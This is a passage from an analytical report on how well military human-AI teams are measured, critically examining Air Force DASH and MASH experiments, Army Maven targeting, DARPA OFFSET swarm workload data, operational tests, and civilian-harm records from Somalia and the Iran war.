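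The Air Force probably has better figures than these. According to the U.S. Department of War, the final demonstrations compared human-only teams with human-machine teams on speed, quantity and quality, and researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' workload. The department published no workload scores, and the only times it released were for the machines.

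### DASH 3: the best tool against a stretched staff

DASH 3, held in September 2025, covered the next decision, building a whole course of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, along with six company teams and one from the Air Force. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Ohlund's claim that the AI systems generated courses of action in under one minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

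These figures compare machines against people. They do not measure how long a battle manager using a tool took to settle on a plan, or how good that plan was. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a starting point. The one-minute figure leaves out the time needed to develop such outputs into a finished plan.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical people. Choosing the best tool after scoring makes it look better than it is. If seven equally good tools each had a true rate of 85 percent, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93 percent. Luck of this size cannot explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but a commander picking a tool in advance should expect less than 97 percent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle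 management’ experiment* reports only that at least one tool made fewer errors than the humans, so the other tools may have done much worse.

Even the reported times are slightly inconsistent. Ohlund said the machines were up to 90 percent faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1.9 minutes, not the reported time of less than one minute. He may have used different baselines or tools for the two statements.

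In a follow-up interview with Breaking Defense, Ohlund explained why the human score was so low. The organizers had deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and put them under time pressure by giving them an hour. They also replaced the classified networks and weapons data the operators normally use with unclassified approximations. Most of the participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

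Ohlund's purpose was reasonable, since battle managers could well face problems in a war that they have never practised. The 48 percent figure may therefore be a fair estimate for a partly junior air staff doing unfamiliar work. It is a poor estimate for a headquarters with naval, space and cyber specialists, and a staff of that kind would normally make many of the decisions that DASH 3 simulated.

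Humans and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and spreadsheets. The humans often forgot or misremembered parts of it, so the exercise was partly a memory test. The developers of the tool that scored 97 percent had normalized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The one minute excludes this work. If it took 20 hours, it would add an hour to each of 20 problems but only 36 seconds to each of 2,000, so how much it matters depends on how often the data change. A fairer test would also give the human planners the cleaned-up data and a way to search it. Their score might then rise well above 48 percent, which would mean much of the benefit came from tidy data rather than machine planning.

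The organizers observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but the exercise was a weak test of the weather error that Claude had described, because the tools never had to consider cloud over a target. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

Generating courses of action is one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's battle-management model. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by about 7 percent. The real steps surely differ in length, and companies could write tools for the others. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that they were not meant to replace planners on their own.

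It is harder to say who would check the plans. A staff sergeant in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Operators like him gain the most from a tool that can plan with those systems, but they are also less likely to notice when it misuses one. Recognizing a bad plan is often easier than writing a good one, so the 48 percent figure does not show how many bad plans they would miss. It is still a reason to measure directly how well they review plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's command-and-control programs, recommends limiting AI at first to narrow uses where operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like. The DASH 3 problems were close to the opposite of such uses.

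### MASH and the search for workload figures

In May 2026 the Air Force held an event called MASH, which connected tools for the three decisions it had previously tested one at a time. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the output of one company's tool to the next. A chain like this can save operators the time of copying results between programs, but it can also pass on mistakes. If three tools were each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors that nobody corrected, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time.

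The only detailed speed claim came from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, whom Henley quotes in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time with the tool, or roughly eight to 12 minutes each. These figures are his recollection rather than logged times, and his team had spent the week practising with developers sitting directly behind them. Over the same fortnight, the laboratory's lead for MASH saw a marked increase in the volume and quality of the plans that participants submitted. Both the tools and the operators were improving, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the software.

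Sochia's estimate is still interesting because it includes people's work. It implies a five- or six-fold gain in speed, close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1 and far below the gains for machines alone. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but this pattern would fit with human work taking up most of the remaining time.

His statement also does not establish whether individual decisions became faster. A team that works on six taskings at once and finishes them all after an hour has six times the throughput of a team that finishes one in that time, but each decision still takes an hour. The higher throughput would help a commander clear a backlog, but it would not help a crew hit a launcher before it moves.

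In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that initial trends showed much faster decisions. Days later, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) presented faster decisions as an Air Force finding, though it also quoted Ohlund's caveat.

Another DASH event followed in July 2026, and the Air Force announced its results in September. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory as saying the event showed that operators in a well-designed human-machine team have more "cognitive resources" to spare. Neither that article nor Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026) gives a workload rating or a decision time. Workload data evidently exist, because a photograph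 in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* shows specialists analysing them during the event.

Without the numbers, Frost's statement could refer to lower questionnaire scores, quicker responses to a second task or the observers' impressions. Lower scores alone would not be conclusive, since operators also report less workload when they stop checking.

### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people and 2,000

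The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps makes a different efficiency claim, about how few people it needs. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practise finding, selecting and striking targets with the Maven Smart System, which applies image-recognition algorithms to sensor data and sends proposed targets to the people who must approve them. The exercises begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

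Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the Iraq cell. Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on unattributed interviews with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and her team watched one development exercise. She does not specify whether "performance" means targets per hour, minutes per target or the share of strikes that hit the correct target.

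The headcounts may not cover the same work. The 20 people all worked inside the targeting cell, whereas the 2,000 may include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop Maven, and their engineers adjusted it between exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, they worked with developers to improve it. An army that replaces analysts with software and engineers may still need far fewer people, but a fair count has to include the engineers. The Iraq cell also faced a live enemy, with civilians nearby, while the corps fired at practice targets.

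One officer has estimated that he could handle 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. This is his personal estimate, not a timed comparison, and it doesn't show where the 75 seconds would be saved. If they had gone on opening files and copying coordinates, nothing would be lost, but if they had included a second look at the image, he would be faster partly because he checked less.

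Probasco describes a more ambitious Army goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. This figure is a hope for the future, not an exercise result. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision, to cover everything from identifying the object to confirming that it is a lawful target.

### What a valid decision time requires

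Nearly all of these figures come from people who sponsor, build or use the tools. Even Claude, the most sceptical of them, belongs to the team that runs DASH. The Air Force has also withheld the names of the participating companies, so buyers cannot check a company's promise of faster planning against how its tool performed. Testing such a promise would require someone without a stake in the product to time a staff using it.

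A tester has to decide when timing starts and ends before the exercise. A sensible start is when a tasking reaches the headquarters, because starting once the tool has its data would leave out preparation time. Timing should end when someone with the authority to act commits to a plan. Ohlund pointed out that in MASH, an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and only prepares options for a general. Timing that stops when those options appear leaves out the general's decision.

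The tester also has to log the steps around the one that the tool speeds up, since a delay may simply move. In this invented example, a tool cuts drafting from 19 minutes to one:

| Minutes spent on | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Entering and correcting data | 2 | 5 |
| Drafting plans | 19 | 1 |
| Checking by the staff | 3 | 8 |
| Choosing by the commander | 5 | 9 |
| Repairing the plan in the units that carry it out | 6 | 8 |
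| Total | 35 | 31 |

Drafting is 19 times faster, but the commander decides after 23 minutes instead of 29, and the units are ready after 31 minutes instead of 35. A better tool might save more time by also shortening the checks, for example by displaying which weather forecast it used. Measuring the gain with either tool requires a log of the whole sequence.

The results also need to include decisions that a staff never reaches. In DASH 1, the software answered more than twice as many dilemmas as the unaided humans. If testers count only completed decisions when they average decision times, a staff can lower its average by leaving hard decisions unmade. Testers can remove that incentive by reporting how many taskings remained open and how long each had waited.

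Exercises also have to measure the quality of plans, because the harm from extra errors could outweigh the benefit of faster decisions. Ideally, a staff alone, a tool alone and a staff using the tool would each plan for every problem, with different crews starting in different conditions. An assistant would rewrite all the plans in one format, since neat tables or odd phrasing could reveal that a machine had helped. Experts who took no part in the exercise would then rate the plans in random order, without knowing who made them or how quickly. Henley reports no such precautions for DASH 3, where the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. Evaluators who know that a plan came from a machine may forgive its flaws or search harder for them, and either would bias the comparison.

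The ratings should go beyond viable or not, because a workable plan can still lose more aircraft than necessary. They should also report the share of problems with at least one viable plan, as well as the share of plans that are viable. Suppose a tool writes 300 plans for each of 20 problems but fails to account for cloud in one problem, so all 300 plans for it fail. The tool scores 95 percent on 6,000 plans, but one commander in 20 has no viable plan. A human staff that writes three independent plans per problem, each with a 48 percent chance of being viable, would leave about one commander in seven without a viable plan. The gap between the tool and the staff is therefore much smaller when measured by problems (95 versus 86 percent) than by plans (95 versus 48 percent).

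Blind judging will matter more as the exercises become harder to score. Ohlund says the Air Force is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, so testers cannot prepare an answer key. Decision times should be easier to measure. In the July 2026 event, Air Force Research Laboratory software recorded how the process ran in each trial, with and without the companies' tools, so the Air Force could already publish decision times for the joint teams.

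## Live field trials and operational tests

Testers cannot pause a field trial to ask questions, as they can in a command-post exercise, because drones are in the air and soldiers may be firing live ammunition. Problems are also harder to repeat, because weather and equipment change from one run to the next. Software can still log times and commands, but workload and situation awareness are much harder to measure.

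### Workload in the OFFSET swarm trials

OFFSET was a program of the US defense research agency DARPA in which teams sent large groups of drones and ground robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one team's "swarm commander" at the final exercise in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and ordered groups of vehicles to search buildings or disable hostile devices. The vehicles planned their own routes. Two people took turns in the role, and the researchers collected data on 12 shifts.

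The researchers estimated the commander's workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone that picked up speech, and a meter that measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned each 30-second stretch of data into estimates of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. Measuring visual workload required an eye tracker, which the commander couldn't wear with the headset, so the researchers substituted an average from a computer model of someone supervising a single aircraft. They weighted the five components equally and scaled the total from 0 to 100. The system updated the estimate every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

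The commander was overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, about half an hour in 17 hours. That is 3.1 percent. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. The overload was unevenly spread:

| Period | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 shifts | 377 of 12,181 | 3.1% |
| 16 November, while official visitors watched | 70 of 432 | 16.2% |
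| 16 November, after most of them left | 57 of 1,216 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, in high wind with a failing network | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 11 November, in a hotel room with 26 simulated vehicles | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |

For the visitors, the team tried to launch every working vehicle at once. The commander would normally have let blocked vehicles clear themselves, but began clearing them manually to get the swarm moving. About 15 minutes before the start, the commander had rated their own stress at the top of the scale. The 16.2 percent figure therefore partly reflects the pressure of a demonstration, though combat would also give a commander reasons to hurry.

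The number of robots did not predict estimated workload well. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when the team had launched only two real drones and the commander was struggling to get orders through a faulty system. The full shift with the highest share of overload was the one in the hotel, where rain had driven the team indoors. Either the 26 simulated vehicles in that shift were harder to command than 91 real ones, or the estimates reflected something other than workload.

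### Sensor estimates and the commanders' own ratings

As the one direct check on the sensor estimates, an experimenter asked the commander about every ten minutes to rate each component of workload from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined the ratings into an overall score. In the hotel shift, the sensor estimates had their highest average of the exercise (51.9) and the commander's ratings had their lowest (22.1). Across all 12 shifts, the published averages for the two measures are almost uncorrelated (−0.11). The correlation is about 0.7 for one commander and −0.7 for the other, but with five shifts from one and seven from the other, both figures could be due to chance.

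The two measures also disagreed within shifts. At 10:43 on 16 November, the workload estimate was 60.6, just in the overload range, while the commander's own rating was 39, the second-lowest of 13 that day. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue raise heart and breathing rates, which probably inflated the estimates of physical workload. The physical workload estimate at 10:43 was 62.8, although the commander was mostly moving hand controllers, so some of the recorded overload was probably stress.

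Equipment faults added to the uncertainty. The noise meter gave usable readings on only five shifts, and on those shifts it covered only 22 percent of the data points. The researchers filled the gaps with random values that had a similar average and spread. Both the auditory and the cognitive estimates use noise readings, so part of each estimate was often based on random values instead of conditions in the trial.

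The self-ratings are not a reliable standard either. On 17 November, the 12:40 rating was missed because of a distraction, so there was no rating during the longest overload, when workload may have been highest. The commanders' later recollections were no more reliable. One commander, who had 114 of the overload estimates, recalled feeling "red lined", while the other, who had 263, did not recall overload affecting performance.

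The sensors' workload estimates rose when a commander was creating many orders and fell to about 35 on 18 November when one was waiting for others to act, so they are useful for finding busy periods within a shift. They are much weaker evidence that a commander was overloaded for 3 percent of the time rather than 10, because the overload threshold of 60 came from earlier modelling and laboratory work, and nobody tested whether commanders made more mistakes above it. Laboratory studies have a similar problem. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), which recorded 64 people doing simulated supervision tasks, also took its reference values from a task model and calls them "pseudo ground truth".

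The software that assigned vehicles to tasks did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones. On one occasion, a commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered safety staff nearby. Both commanders named this kind of manual selection as a cause of high workload.

### One commander and a large support team

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* presents the result without qualification. On 16 November, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, but the team had only 91 real ones, so at least 12 were simulated. Two commanders shared the work when the team set out its largest real swarm, of 140 vehicles.

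Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the scenario had disabled. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of another OFFSET swarm, lists five human roles, and its commander left direct control of the swarm to an operator. The trials are good evidence that one expert can direct a very large swarm from a headset, but they do not show how many soldiers an army would need to run one.

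Both commanders had also worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. They knew its faults and could repair some of them during a mission, which a newly trained soldier could not. A finished product should need fewer repairs, though.

Printed codes that the robots' cameras could easily read represented enemies, civilians and explosives. The commander therefore seldom had to question whether a reported enemy was really an enemy, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. For the same reason, the trials provide little evidence about over-reliance. Adams and colleagues expect that a recognition system that made more errors or displayed its confidence might increase workload.

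### Measuring awareness when nobody can stop the action

SAGAT depends on freezing a simulation, so testers in the field have mostly used questionnaires. Green, Armstrong and Mantua, in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describe current practice as inconsistent and rarely objective. Soldiers can fill in a questionnaire after a mission, but missions are often long, so they may be tired and remember poorly what they knew at a given moment. MARS, a rating scale written for infantry missions, did not predict mission performance in pooled research.

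For equipment that might affect awareness but was not designed to improve it, they suggest that a well-tested questionnaire may be enough to check that awareness has not fallen. For equipment meant to improve awareness, as most command systems and surveillance sensors are, they recommend stating in advance which level of awareness should improve, then comparing operators on the new and old systems with objective measures.

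| Option | Cost in realism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the mission | Almost none | Operators don't know what they missed |
| Ratings by an expert observer | Little | The observer has to infer awareness from behaviour |
| Logged behaviour, such as time to respond to an important event | Almost none | Testers have to show beforehand that the behaviour reflects awareness |
| Questions in a simulator | High, since the operator leaves the field | Performance may differ in real conditions |
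| Questions during a short side trial | Moderate to high, since the mission is simpler and pauses | Takes time and covers only some of the operators |
| Scoring the reports that soldiers send anyway | Little, if testers already know where the targets are | Nobody has validated it |

A separate side trial is probably the best way to measure situation awareness for most command systems. It would last less than a day and use some of the same soldiers and equipment, with a mission simple enough for testers to know the true situation throughout. The rest of the test could run without interruption. But testers would measure awareness and mission success in different runs, so they could not easily tell whether the crews that lost vehicles were those that had lost track of the enemy.

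Scoring soldiers' reports would avoid this separation. Commanders already tell their units which facts they most need, known as essential elements of information. Green and colleagues suggest measuring how many of these facts a unit reports, how many reports are correct and how long the reports take. If there are 50 facts and a unit reports 40, of which 36 are right, its reports are 80 percent complete and 90 percent accurate. However, an operator who sends no report may have seen the target but been too busy to report it. If an AI aid drafts the reports, testers should keep both the drafts and the final versions to see which errors the operator corrected.

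Unpiloted vehicles and free-play battles between two forces make the true situation harder to establish. Green and colleagues concede that scoring reports from such a battle would also require a more controlled side trial. Brain sensors might eventually measure situation awareness without the interruption. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by recording the brain's electrical activity in 29 people and its blood oxygen in 24. The failures of OFFSET's much simpler noise meter suggest that brain sensors would need considerably more work before they were reliable in the field.

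### What the Pentagon's test office has published

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that assessing operators' workload, fatigue and frustration is "more critical than ever" as the US military adopts more AI, and that surveys are often the only way to do it. Existing rating scales may need revision. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) says that test pilots' scales, including the Bedford workload scale, assume that a human's skill and judgement shape the result, and that nobody has yet developed one for aircraft with AI.

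Public test results seldom give enough detail to compare workload, decision time and mission success. One example is IBCS, the Army's air-defence command system, which links radars and launchers so that soldiers can direct them from one operations centre. It is highly automated, though DOT&E does not describe it as AI-enabled. In its latest reported test, in October 2025, soldiers used it to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles while facing interference, according to the Army's account in Sherman (2025), *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. If those were the only two attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 16 to 100 percent. The two intercepts also do not show how much time the crew had left or how hard it worked.

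The main operational test of IBCS, from August 2021 to October 2022, was much broader, combining simulations, sustained live air operations and three missile flight tests. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* says evaluators considered whether soldiers had the information to carry out the mission, whether they could operate the system, and how often it broke down. All the results are classified, but an earlier trial, in 2016, shows what they might contain. It included three 72-hour missions, but DOT&E reported that immature software and limited training had restricted the operators to basic air-defence tasks. The trial could therefore show that the system was not ready, but not how a trained crew would cope with a complex attack.

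Even recent live tests can be narrow. In 2023 the Army connected one new radar to one IBCS operations centre for four days of live air testing, which DOT&E described as uncontested. A crew with a single radar and no enemy interference has little reason to doubt its displays.

The clearest public example of measures disagreeing comes from the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that overlays maps, night vision and a view from the weapon's sight on what a soldier sees. It is an augmented-reality display rather than an AI aid, but the Army likewise expected it to improve awareness and speed up decisions in combat. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports two tests in 2022. In the March test, one version met its reliability requirement and had a better display on some units, but soldiers were no more satisfied with their ability to detect and recognize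 enemy forces.

In the June test, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the next version, IVAS 1.0, and one with its existing equipment.

| Measure | Result with IVAS 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Mission success | Lower than with existing equipment |
| Targets hit, on the range for pairs of soldiers | Fewer |
| Time to engage targets, on the same range | Longer |
| Physical effects | Most soldiers reported at least one symptom, such as eyestrain or nausea |
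| Preference | Soldiers preferred their existing equipment |

DOT&E's public summary gives no hit rates, times or workload scores, but the direction of the results is still informative. Soldiers were both slower and less accurate with the headset, so there was no trade-off between speed and accuracy. The evidence from whole missions is weaker, because only one of the three missions used the old equipment, and it would come out best one time in three even if the equipment made no difference. Results from the firing range support the same conclusion with many more shots, although soldiers had far more practice with their old equipment.

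Soldiers' opinions matched their performance in this case, but the Army had not prepared well to use those opinions. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 audit that found the Army had not defined suitable measures of user acceptance. Without a standard set in advance, officials can dismiss complaints as unfamiliarity or treat them as decisive, depending on what they want to do. The Army planned an improved headset but cancelled the April 2025 assessment of it. DOT&E says the Army will not test, produce or field any version of IVAS, so no operational test will establish whether the improvements would have helped soldiers.

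Independent results may become scarcer. According to Legis1's summary of a June 2026 Government Accountability Office report, DOT&E has a depleted workforce and 173 weapon programs to oversee.

### Field trials and rare AI errors

A good aid may make no errors during a field trial, as in a short laboratory session, so the trial cannot show whether the crew would catch one. The failures at OFFSET were mostly lost connections, crashed software and falling drones. These are easier to notice than a wrong label given with high confidence, so a commander who coped with them might still accept the wrong label.

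Planting errors in an AI's recommendations is harder in the field than in a laboratory. A false "hostile" label on a live-fire range could lead someone to shoot at the wrong place, and mixing simulated targets with real equipment is also risky. Both OFFSET commanders said it was stressful to choose simulated vehicles while real ones were also connected. Testers could plant wrong recommendations in a separate trial with the same crew and displays but no live weapons, and use the live runs to measure time and mission success under realistic conditions.

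The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (trust that matches how well the system works) during development to avoid expensive redesign. Before the final test, developers can repeat a planted error with many crews and change the display if most of them miss it. The crews should not include the people who built the aid, since the builders already know where it tends to fail.

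## Combat records of speed, human review and harm

Combat should be the best test of whether a human-AI team achieves its purpose, because it is the only setting where the enemy, the civilians and the losses are all real. Armed forces publish target counts and occasionally a processing time, while journalists and monitoring groups piece together some of the harm. Hardly anyone outside the military can connect either kind of information to what a particular operator saw and decided.

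### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The figure comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day, but it gives no source for that limit.

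It is also unclear how much Maven helped. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven combined sensor data into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated plans for the attack. The total would not distinguish a launcher that Maven found an hour earlier from a headquarters that analysts had listed years earlier.

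Many of the first day's 1,000 targets probably came from a list of fixed targets that the US military has compiled over decades, which Albergotti (2026) describes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If most did, the first day's total depended heavily on how many aircraft and missiles were ready. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after one month at 13,000, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. This slowdown is consistent with the prepared targets running low, but munitions shortages could also have caused it.

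A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the review of each target could have taken longer. Fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each, and Albergotti's sources describe checks in the day or two before a strike. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, software that eliminated the gathering time would make the work 33 times as fast without shortening the analysis.

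CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but it cites no measurement of rigour. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, believes operators have far too little time to review targets, though he gives no measured times. The number of strikes is compatible with both views.

A target struck is an output in McCormick's terms. It contributes to mission effectiveness only if the target list identifies the object correctly, the strike disables it, the enemy cannot easily replace it, and its loss advances the purpose of the war. O'Connor reports that in July the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The campaign was nearly complete when measured by targets struck, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that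 entered the Strait of Hormuz.

However, the state of the war does not show that Maven failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed, and Feldstein blames leaders who mistook the speed and scale of strikes for victory. The outcome of a war depends on many things, including its aims, the enemy's reserves and what allies do. Mission outcomes are the measures closest to what a commander wants, but the outcome of a whole war is almost useless for judging one tool. Intermediate outcomes are more useful, such as whether a launcher that Maven helped to target fired again, or how many civilians died per strike.

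### Aircraft saved by a faster warning

One claim from the same war links a processing time to such an outcome. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports May 2026 testimony to a Senate committee by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of the US Air Force's special operations command. Top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats had to be converted to a lower classification before aircrews could receive it. Conley said this would have taken people 20 to 30 minutes, and that a small team using AI tools did it in two or three seconds.

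The causal link is more plausible here than in most claims about speed. An aircraft flying at 350 km/h covers about 120 to 175 km in 20 to 30 minutes, so a crew could enter the range of a missile battery before a warning about it arrived. A pilot who receives a warning can turn away at once, unlike a crew that has to wait for permission to fire.

Conley told the senators that his command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days. Seck reports no number of aircraft and no method of estimating one. Avoided losses cannot be observed, so any such number must be calculated. As an invented example, suppose crews received 200 warnings and changed course after 150 of them. If 5 percent of those 150 aircraft would otherwise have been shot down, the tool saved seven or eight. At 0.5 percent, it saved fewer than one. Logs can show how many warnings crews received and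 how often they changed course, but estimating the percentage that would have been shot down requires a model of Iranian air defences, and the claim depends mostly on that percentage.

By the time of the hearing, Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E fighter and an A-10 attack aircraft. These losses cannot show whether the fast warnings helped, because losses also depend on routes, jamming and how many missile batteries earlier strikes had destroyed. Comparing crews that received fast warnings with similar crews that received slow ones would provide better evidence. So would a count of false warnings, since a crew that turns away from a threat that isn't there may abandon its mission. Conley described the humans as "on the loop" rather than involved throughout the process, which makes the tool's own error rate more important.

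### Somalia before and after Maven

The most systematic public evidence on harm comes from a much earlier version of Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used records from Airwars, a group that documents civilian casualties, to examine US strikes in Somalia. Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the analysis's counts for the two years on either side of that date, from which the last row follows by division:

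| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths would therefore be expected from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 come from the higher rate per strike. The distinction matters to an evaluator because a tool can increase total harm by making more strikes possible, without making any single strike less careful.

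The rise in the rate is statistically weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly one time in four. Deaths also cluster, so a few especially deadly strikes could account for the extra 19 deaths. The counts are minimums based on alleged strikes, and a change in how many deaths local sources reported would look like a change in how many occurred.

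US policy changed at about the same time as the technology. Shortly before Maven arrived in 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could increase the number of strikes, the risk of each strike, or both.

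The comparison is weaker still because the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. A better analysis would divide the four years into three periods: strict rules without Maven, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with Maven. Only the change between the last two periods would be evidence of Maven's effect, and it would be hard to measure because the middle period had so few strikes. The best comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes that did not, but Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the military keeps secret how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria Maven assisted. The public records for Somalia do not identify the strikes Maven assisted either.

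Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, and the burden of proof is on those who claim an improvement. The figures also do not show that Maven increased harm per strike. The same figures could result if Maven made each strike somewhat safer while looser rules made each strike considerably more dangerous. The comparison is evidence that civilians were not safer overall after Maven came into use.

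There is some evidence about the technology, but it doesn't come from these strikes. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 percent. Somalia was familiar terrain, because developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Palantir, which became the main contractor after Google withdrew, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The public figures neither support nor refute that claim.

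Even when the AI's contribution to a strike is known, the strike's outcome can be hard to evaluate. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review.

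The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the time to decision was presumably short. Whether the team as a whole was right depends on who was in the vehicle. That remains in dispute, and identifying the occupants was not part of the software's task. An evaluator who used the military's finding would score the strike the opposite way from one who used Barakat's account.

### The Minab school strike

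On the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes the findings of a UN fact-finding mission, which concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156, and Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a toll of 182.

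The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It stood within the base's outer wall, but Iran had fenced it off and converted it. Another analysis of the images, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates its separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone who compared old and recent images could therefore have seen changes going back about a decade.

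By late September the US military had still not officially acknowledged the strike, though Admiral Cooper had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In March, officials described a preliminary inquiry that found the United States likely responsible. According to Just Security, the inquiry's explanation was that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target because it had once been part of the base. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the finding who gave much the same explanation. These accounts agree with one another and with the satellite images, so the outdated label is very probably real, but the military has not published the documents.

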